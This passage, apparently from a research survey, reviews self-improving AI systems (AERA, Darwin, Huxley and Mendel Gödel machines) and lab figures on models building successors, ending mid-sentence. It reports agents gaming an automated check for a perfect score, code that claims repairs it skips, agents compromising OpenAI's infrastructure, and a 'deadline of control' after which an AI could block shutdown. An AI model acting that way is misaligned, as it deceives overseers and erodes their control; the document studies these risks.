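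AERA's self-improvement is recursive in a modest sense. Its existing models help determine which inputs it stores for building new ones, so better models can lead it to learn more useful things later. The algorithm that turns those inputs into models stays the same.

AERA can also record its own operation and build models of it. Nivel and colleagues hoped AERA would learn which sequences of models it routinely uses and compile them into faster machine code. They had implemented the self-modelling but did not use it to control the system in their demonstration.

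### Learning an interview by watching

The demonstration system, S1, observed two people hold an interview by simulated videoconference. Each saw the other as an animated figure behind a table with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and S1 received this data along with the output of a speech recogniser and a program that analysed pitch and pauses. S1 then took the place of either the interviewer or the interviewee and talked with a person.

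S1 started with a small *seed* of code written by the designers. The seed included commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and models of what those commands do. It also included categories for the input, such as colour and type of object, and a few drives. One drive was to please the interviewer, which meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
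|---|---|---|
| Task | moving cubes and spheres on request | an interview about recycling six objects |
| Language | a few sentence patterns | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors reported afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 learned to grab an object before moving it, to connect "there" with a pointing gesture, and to use "it" for an object mentioned earlier. It also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person. In the second, it learned to put sentences together, answer questions about materials and recycling, and take turns, though slightly more slowly than the people did.

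The most interesting result involved interviews with a time limit. S1 had watched an interviewer interrupt the interviewee near the end of an interview that was about to run over. When S1 was the interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately gave unusually long answers to the first questions, a situation S1 had never encountered. S1 predicted that the interview would run over and interrupted. This suggests that S1 had learned something about why people interrupt, as well as when they usually do.

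Nivel and colleagues inspected videos for errors and used a statistical method that finds sequences of events recurring at similar intervals. The same question-and-answer pattern was the most common in conversations between two people and in those where S1 took either role, although the conversations between people contained more complex patterns. The researchers wrote that the results show "without doubt" that S1 had mastered the communication methods it observed.

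That is a strong claim for such a narrow test. In the first experiment S1 watched two of its developers, and in the second it was tested with one of the people it had watched. The people improvised, but they used a limited vocabulary and set of actions and tried not to make mistakes. Nivel and colleagues expected the skills to carry over to other people but did not test this. S1 also kept watching until it could predict all the main types of event, so an error-free performance afterwards is less surprising than it sounds.

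The report compares S1 with people but not with another learning system given the same seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the result depends on AERA's design. It also does not measure whether S1 learned faster as its models improved, which would have been evidence of recursive self-improvement. S1 had to watch for 480 times as long in the second experiment as in the first. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the far greater number of possible sentences, and say it was too early to judge whether the design would scale to harder tasks.

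They also acknowledge that S1 could not easily discover hidden causes, that its models handled only linear relationships directly, and that it had no curiosity that would lead it to run its own experiments.

### Teaching before the deadline

Steunebrink thinks the safety of a system that grows from a seed depends more on its teachers than on its programmers. He wants people to raise it from "baby beginnings" and test repeatedly whether it understands how a chain of actions could break an ethical constraint. He says its ethical values must become stable before the "deadline of control", the point at which it can physically prevent people from switching it off or persuade them not to.

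This plan is hard to reconcile with reversible change. Teachers can correct a bad value before the deadline, but afterwards they depend on the system to correct itself, and stable values are designed to be hard to change. The teachers also need tests that distinguish a system that understands a constraint from one that has only obeyed it so far. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* only begins to develop a theory of such tests. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety, supported the project, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gives the recommended grant as $196,650.

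### AERA since the demonstration

Work on AERA continued in Iceland. According to Computer Weekly's *Icelandic research could revolutionise AI*, Cisco gave the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) a two-year grant in 2020 to develop a prototype that generates and tests hypotheses. IIIM's *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?* (2024) credits AERA with the abilities that Thórisson would want a test of general intelligence to measure, including innovation and the pursuit of new objectives. These are the institute's claims about its own system, and they go well beyond what the interviews established.

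OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* still describes the system, now also called Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, as under development in 2026. Its code is public. The newest papers in OpenAERA's *Publications* date from 2023, though the list covers only key publications and may omit some. The 2023 papers cover causal reasoning under uncertainty and systems that explain themselves. In the list's evaluation section, the papers on AERA learning to communicate are from 2014, and the later ones cover how to evaluate AI systems in general.

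## Coding agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines

Unlike AERA, which started from a small seed and had to learn almost everything else, a coding agent starts with a large language model that can already write software. The *agent code* is an ordinary program around the model that gives it instructions, provides tools for reading and editing files, and determines when a job is finished. A coding agent can edit its own agent code, since that is also software.

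By 2025 several research groups had built agents that repeatedly rewrote their own code, using programming tests to choose which versions to build on. Two of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but rely on tests instead of proofs.

### What "self" covers

Suppose an agent's only editing tool replaces whole files. To fix one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to reproduce the other 1,999, and it may make a mistake in any of them. If the agent gives itself a tool that replaces a single passage, it makes fewer mistakes even though the model is the same. The new tool also helps the next time the agent edits its own code.

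The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the agent code and its stored versions as the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can change, and counts the model, the software projects the agent works on and the test results as outside resources. The "self" that improves is therefore a fairly small program, and much of its ability comes from a model it cannot alter.

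The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (2023), was an early system of this kind. It used a program that called a language model to improve other programs, and then applied that program to itself. It judged each new version by the quality of the solutions that version produced, much as Schmidhuber had proposed in 1987 to judge a breeding procedure by the programs it bred. Gödel Agent (2024) could inspect and replace parts of its own code while running. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent's loop as reading its current algorithm, measuring its performance, changing the code and calling itself again.

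In 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) applied the idea to a complete software project. A single agent solved programming tasks and edited the code it ran on, always building on the best version so far. Its developers reported that its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

Most of the evidence about self-rewriting agents comes from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In each SWE-bench task, an agent gets a real Python project and a report of a problem, then changes the code to solve it. Hidden tests check whether the solution works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that people have checked. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages.

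### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

An agent that always builds on its best version can get stuck, because a change that lowers the score today may make a much better change possible later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore kept an archive of old versions, any of which could become the starting point for a new one. The archive begins with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The machine then repeats these steps:

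1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent code.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The machine tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child does well enough, the machine tests it on 50 more, and it tests the strongest SWE-bench agents on another 140.
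5. It adds the child to the archive if the child still runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the child.

This acceptance rule is very lenient. The success-story algorithm undid any change that failed to raise the agent's reward rate, but the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a child that scores worse than its parent. The score matters mainly when the machine chooses the next parent. Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

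weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those that have had few children so far. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

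A has the highest score, but the machine has already tried it four times, so B is now the most likely parent. The machine could even choose C.

The agent can rewrite its tools, instructions and working loop, but not the archive, the formula for choosing parents or the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed to save computing time, and suggest letting the agent edit them in future. A separate model, o1, diagnoses the agent's failures. In the Polyglot experiment, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit its code and o3-mini to solve the exercises.

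### What it gained, and at what cost

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The best human-designed, open-source agent checked by the SWE-bench team solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

The improvements were of a kind a programmer would recognise. One descendant could view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file. A later one replaced the overwriting tool with one that swaps a single passage and fails if the passage occurs more than once. Another checked its work before submitting it and started again, up to three times in all, if it had changed nothing or only the project's tests.

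On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises the machine used during its search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The smaller gain is the better estimate, because the machine selected the winning agent partly for doing well on those 50 exercises.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the machine to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
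|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

They conclude that both the archive and self-editing are essential. The last row is weaker evidence for the archive than it looks, because that version lacked both an archive and any selection for performance. It replaced every agent with its latest working child, whatever the child scored. The second row is a fairer test, and by that comparison the archive adds about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

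A run of the full machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions without an archive or without self-editing cost about $10,000 each, so the full machine cost more than twice as much for the same number of rounds.

The best SWE-bench agent also outperformed the first agent with models it had not used during the search. It solved 59.5% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the first agent, and 33.0% with o3-mini, against 23.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that the Polyglot agent transferred to other models too, but its gain almost disappeared. The score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three exercises out of 225 in each case.

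Transfer between the two benchmarks is more impressive. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the initial agent and nearly as many as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent.

### Does a better agent make better edits?

The case for calling this recursive self-improvement rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, because editing agent code is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

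Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, checked this against the machine's public logs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. If anything, children of stronger parents improved slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The average SWE-bench edit in the main run raised the score by 1.1 percentage points. A typical edit fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6 that had worked.

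The edits also did not seem to address the failures that had prompted them. The machine usually draws the failed task at random, so Rong He could compare how often an edit repaired that task with how often it repaired the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, while chance would have given about 16. An effect of eight percentage points or more would probably have shown up. The edits may still have been useful, because o1 had instructions to propose general improvements rather than fixes for one task. But an edit that removes the cause of a failure should usually repair that failure more often than it repairs others, unless the failures share a cause. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

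Scores can rise a long way even if edits have no effect on average, as long as some edits help and the machine builds on those. Rong He estimates that the edits' real effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Suppose an agent scoring 20% has ten children, and the average change is zero. The best of the ten will then score about 30% on average. If that child has ten children of its own, the best of those may score near 40%.

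To see whether this could explain the results, Rong He simulated the machine with edits that had no effect on average. The best agent reached 51% in the median simulated run, against 50% in the real experiment. When the first agent made all the edits, the simulated median was 44%, with nine runs in ten between 31% and 59%. The real figure was 39%. The 11-point advantage of self-editing on SWE-bench could therefore be due to luck, since the comparison appears to rest on one run of each version. The simulation used measurements from those same runs, and Rong He notes that it does not rule out other explanations.

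The results give only thin evidence that the machine was getting better at improving itself. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits. This could mean that improved agents were less likely to break themselves. The figure was also 32.5% for the version without an archive, which edited itself too, but its agents hardly improved, so that result is compatible with this explanation.

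### Higher scores without better work

Like EURISKO, a machine that selects changes by their scores will sometimes keep one that raises the score without improving anything else. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a side experiment. The underlying model sometimes reported using a tool when it had not, and they rewarded agents for removing this fault. One variant got a perfect score by changing what the automatic check could detect, while the fault remained. Another reduced the fault but scored lower.

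The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such tricks were more common when the agents could see it. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 could see the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposed an improvement, so it could in principle have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The transfer to Polyglot also suggests that the agent had learned more than particular answers.

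### Judging an agent by its descendants

If a high score doesn't make an agent good at improving itself, it is a poor basis for choosing parents. Wang and colleagues, a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology that includes Schmidhuber, built the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address this problem. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a *clade*, an ancestor and all its descendants.

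Suppose two agents have each attempted 60 tasks and have three children, and each child has attempted 20 tasks. The first agent scores higher, but its children are worse than it is. The second has a lower score and better children:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Children's tests passed | 18 of 60 (30%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Whole clade | 48 of 120 (40%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

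The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives the first agent nearly twice the weight of the second, since they have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the last row, which favours the second. A clade's pass rate after only a few tests may be due to luck, so the machine draws a random number for each agent from a range centred near that rate and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide after a few tests and narrow after many. With these figures and only these two candidates, the second agent would be chosen about 94% of the time early in the search. The ranges become narrower as the budget runs out, so the machine gradually stops exploring and concentrates on the agents whose clades have the highest pass rates.

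The machine uses a clade's pass rate to estimate its *clade-metaproductivity*, which Wang and colleagues define as the expected score of the best agent the clade will contain at the end of the search. The two can differ, since a clade with one excellent descendant and nine failures is valuable but has a low average. To reduce this problem, the machine gives more tests to agents that are already doing well, so their results count for more in the clade's pass rate.

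The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a whole batch of tasks, even if the child fails the early ones. After each test, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either runs another test or creates a new agent. It creates an agent when the number of agents is no larger than the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests, this gives about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each.

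To check the central claim, Wang and colleagues compared the measure that each system uses to choose parents with the best score that any descendant later achieved. A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it is no help at all. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests:

| System | Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
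|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | clade's pass rate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

For the last row, they left out the agent's own tests and the branch with the best descendant, so that the measure didn't include the result it was meant to predict. The result supports their claim that an agent's own score is a poor guide. The clade's pass rate is a better one, but how much better depends on the calculation. When every agent counts equally, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.51, only slightly above SICA's 0.44. Each correlation also comes from a different search, with different agents. And since an agent with many descendants has more chances to produce a good one, a system that gives more children to the agents it rates highly will partly confirm its own predictions.

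### The theorem about a perfect measure

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true clade-metaproductivity of every agent could behave exactly as a Gödel machine would. The theorem holds under assumptions that make the Gödel machine's task much easier:

- Only the score of the final agent matters, and the machine earns nothing on the way.
- Every test is repeatable, so earlier events don't affect its result.
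- Proofs cost nothing.
- Each self-modification uses up exactly one unit of a fixed budget.

In this setting, a Gödel machine compares a parent with its newest child and keeps one of them to produce the next child. Suppose the parent scores 50% and the child 40%, and three modifications remain. The expected final score is 52% if the search continues from the parent and 60% if it continues from the child. To maximize the expected final score, the machine should keep the child despite its lower current score.

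Those two expected scores are the clade-metaproductivities of parent and child if the machine also makes the best choice at every later step. A system that has both values only has to pick the larger one, which is the choice the Gödel machine would prove best. In a tie, the system and the Gödel machine both keep the parent.

The proof is sound, but little follows from it about the system that Wang and colleagues built. Nobody can look up the true values, because they depend on edits that no agent has written yet. The theorem doesn't specify how close an estimate has to be, or how much harm a wrong one does. The assumptions also remove two of the main difficulties in Schmidhuber's design, which had a single, unrepeatable life and used up part of it on proofs. The theorem does establish that these values are the right ones to estimate, since even a perfect measure of present ability would not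 be enough to make the best choice.

### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent, models and budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the smaller GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks. The time is how many hours each system had processors reserved.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Hours | Polyglot (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
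| First agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | – | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.38 times as much computing time as the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, and nearly seven times as much on Polyglot. Both ran 800 tests, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine saved time largely by letting every processor start a new job as soon as it finished the last one. These times don't measure the cost of running the language models. SICA has no SWE-bench time because it got stuck after 360 tests, when its requests became too long for the model.

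The differences in score are small. On 60 tasks, 56.7% is 34 tasks and 53.3% is 32, so the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks. The methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is mildly encouraging, but showing that one is better would take repeated runs.

In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, another set of 300 tasks. On the 207 that don't also appear in Verified, it solved 40.1% with GPT-5-mini. With the same model, the first agent solved 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, solved 39.6%. With GPT-5, the final agent solved 47.8% of these tasks, while the leading version of SWE-agent, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3%. Wang and colleagues call this human-level agent design, which is a fair description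 of a near-tie on one benchmark. The two systems were one task apart in both comparisons, though in only the first did they use the same model.

A test of a whole agent can easily miss useless code, so a good score doesn't show that every part of the program works. Wang and colleagues single out one self-modification for making several improvements in a row. It contains a function that reports an attempt to fix errors automatically but, according to its own comments, skips the actual repairs to avoid side effects.

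### Learning from more than one failure

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method but changes what an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or its own and another agent's attempts at the same task. When it sees another agent's attempt, it adapts a useful behavior from that agent without copying its code. These comparisons need no extra tests because the archive already contains the attempts.

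The rationale is that comparing failures narrows down the possible causes. Suppose a task depends on ten features of the agent code, and one of them is faulty. An agent that guesses from a single failure is right one time in ten. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three of those features, an agent that guesses among the three is right one time in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified model in which each feature is either right or wrong. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound, because if the two failures had different causes, the features they share might all be fine.

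*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that changes to the agent code alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The resulting code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper also quotes a score of 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but the two used different models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the new kinds of edit.

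Rong He's analysis gives a reason to test the explanation separately. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits did not respond to the failure that prompted them, better evidence about failures may not be what makes the Mendel Gödel Machine work. Yet Rong He found that relevant feedback can help in controlled experiments with small models that revised their own written instructions. One model repaired a failure more often, by 20 percentage points, when it saw that failure than when it saw a similar one. A second model's gain of 7 points could have been chance. Repairing the failure did not reliably make the model better at questions it had not seen.

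### How far to trust SWE-bench

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder described the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the tasks during training. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

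These faults distort claims about absolute ability more than comparisons between an agent and its ancestor. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers both agents' scores, and both can use a solution the model memorized in training. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is too large to dismiss on these grounds. But the faults could still inflate a gain, because better tools might help a model reproduce a memorized solution, and a search that tries dozens of agents may select one that happens to suit the faulty tests.

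Small differences in score are less reliable. If faulty tests were as common among the 60 tasks as in the whole benchmark, about ten of the 60 would have them, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine led by two tasks. Rong He estimates that an unchanged agent's score varies by up to about 3.3 points between runs, which is as large as that lead. The 60 tasks also come from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do on other kinds of software.

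The results on other benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence than their size suggests. The best evidence is that the agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, which was not used in that run. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it. SWE-bench Lite is a less independent test, since its tasks come from the same collection as those in SWE-bench Verified.

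### When an old score is no longer true

The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't rerun an agent's old tests, so the agent keeps a good score in the archive even if the world changes and it would now fail. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the outdated score concerns safety.

The study used small programs that decide whether a user may carry out an action. The first version checks permission every time. A language model then edits the program so that it needs less computation, for example by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes. The edited program passes all the tests. Later, the service starts letting one user pass permission on to another. If the first user then loses permission, the second should lose it too, but the second user's token doesn't change, so the edited program still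 allows an action that the original would have blocked.

The researchers ran 48 searches with two existing frameworks, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and managing the archive. After the rules changed, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 searches, even though the archive already contained a correct program in each of them. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rules and updated their scores, the number of unsafe programs fell to zero, but a separate set of tests that the search had never used still found three unsafe programs.

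A stricter test is not enough unless the system also has a plan for when every version fails. When the current program and both proposed replacements failed, a system that kept the current program stayed unsafe every time, while one that restored the original program was safe every time. Tětek and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for an almost optimal agent, which was to restore its first policy. Restoring the original program works only if it is still correct, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend testing it too, and stopping altogether if no version passes.

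The searches could be made safe and still improve the programs. In the researchers' main experiment, searches that used full testing, or returned to older programs that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that needed over 43% fewer computing resources to run, not counting the resources used for testing. But these programs are much simpler than coding agents, and the researchers had written tests that could detect the danger once it appeared. When a real system changes, such tests may not exist.

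### The limits of fixed weights

The newest systems can modify more of the self-improvement process or aim to reduce its cost. Hyperagents (2026) lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools while working on a task, without a separate search beforehand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* proposes scoring edits before running them, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) aims to do without evaluation. Testing accounts for much of the cost, so the savings could be considerable. But scoring an edit before running it requires predicting its effect, which is hard when a typical edit breaks almost as many tasks as it fixes.

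These changes to the agent code leave the underlying model unchanged. Better tools and a better working loop let a model use more of the ability it already has, and the results with Qwen suggest that the unused part can be large. Once the agent code uses the model well, though, further edits can add little. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their machine. They add that as models improve, some of the agent code that people or machines have developed may become unnecessary.

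"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" suggests that a future version could rewrite the script that trains its model, so that its "self" would include the model's weights. The paper does not test this because training a large model takes too much computing power for such an experiment. The companies that train these models have that power and already use their models to help build the next ones.

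## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones

When an AI company trains a new language model, the whole laboratory improves, including its staff, its computers and the models it already has. The current model writes code and runs experiments for the people building its successor, but it does not change its own weights. If the successor is better at this work, the model after that may arrive sooner, which would make the laboratory's self-improvement recursive.

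Since June 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published figures on how much their models help build the next ones. Most of these figures measure how much work the models do, not whether the models are also improving faster, which is harder to determine.

### What models do and what people keep

OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), sorted the output of its coding agents using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. The list has six phases:

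| Phase | Work |
|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | code and datasets |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models |
| Analyse | experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions |

In January 2026 the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their output had grown in every category, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. Staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so they still control the laboratory's acceptance rule.

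OpenAI's staff used that control in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it put further restrictions on one model, Astra, because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the work OpenAI analysed, but increased computing for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

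### Anthropic's figures on code and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), is the source of the most quoted figure. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Some of the rest was generated by other tools, so people typed less than a fifth of the merged code.

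In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, the fixes did not speed up work on the next model by four years.

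A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model is closer to research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative. But the test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, and research of that kind is the easiest to automate.

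Anthropic has also given agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents' method may have suited the test better than the underlying problem.

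Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in records of real work when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models the work up to each point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

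The person had chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, where the person's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall. The trend suggests that the models' research judgment is improving, but the test doesn't show that it has overtaken people's.

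### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

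Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by taking about 15,000 tasks from Slack messages and other internal records of July 2026 and grouping them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how the staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

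The cut-off between levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that in February Claude did slightly too little of many tasks to count as leading them, and by August it did slightly more of each. The share it leads could then rise from almost nothing to a quarter, although people's working days had changed much less. The cut-off can hide a large change too, since Claude could take over much more of the work within AL3 without affecting the 26%.

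Supervising agents can involve little human attention to any one action. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people.

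### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

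The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. A person who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours reaches 3.1, whatever the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

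OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. From January to July, the success rate generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. Agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably need at least as much on the longer tasks in OpenAI's definition. This is compatible with calling the system an intern, since interns need supervision, but the work still takes up researchers' time.

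Researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that period, so the agents may account for only part of the increase. In a smaller change, researchers now ask one another for less technical help. One team stopped holding its regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments because attendance fell.

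### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five spent waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If models make the coding ten times faster, it takes half a week and the whole project takes 5.5 weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five weeks and be only twice as fast.

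Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

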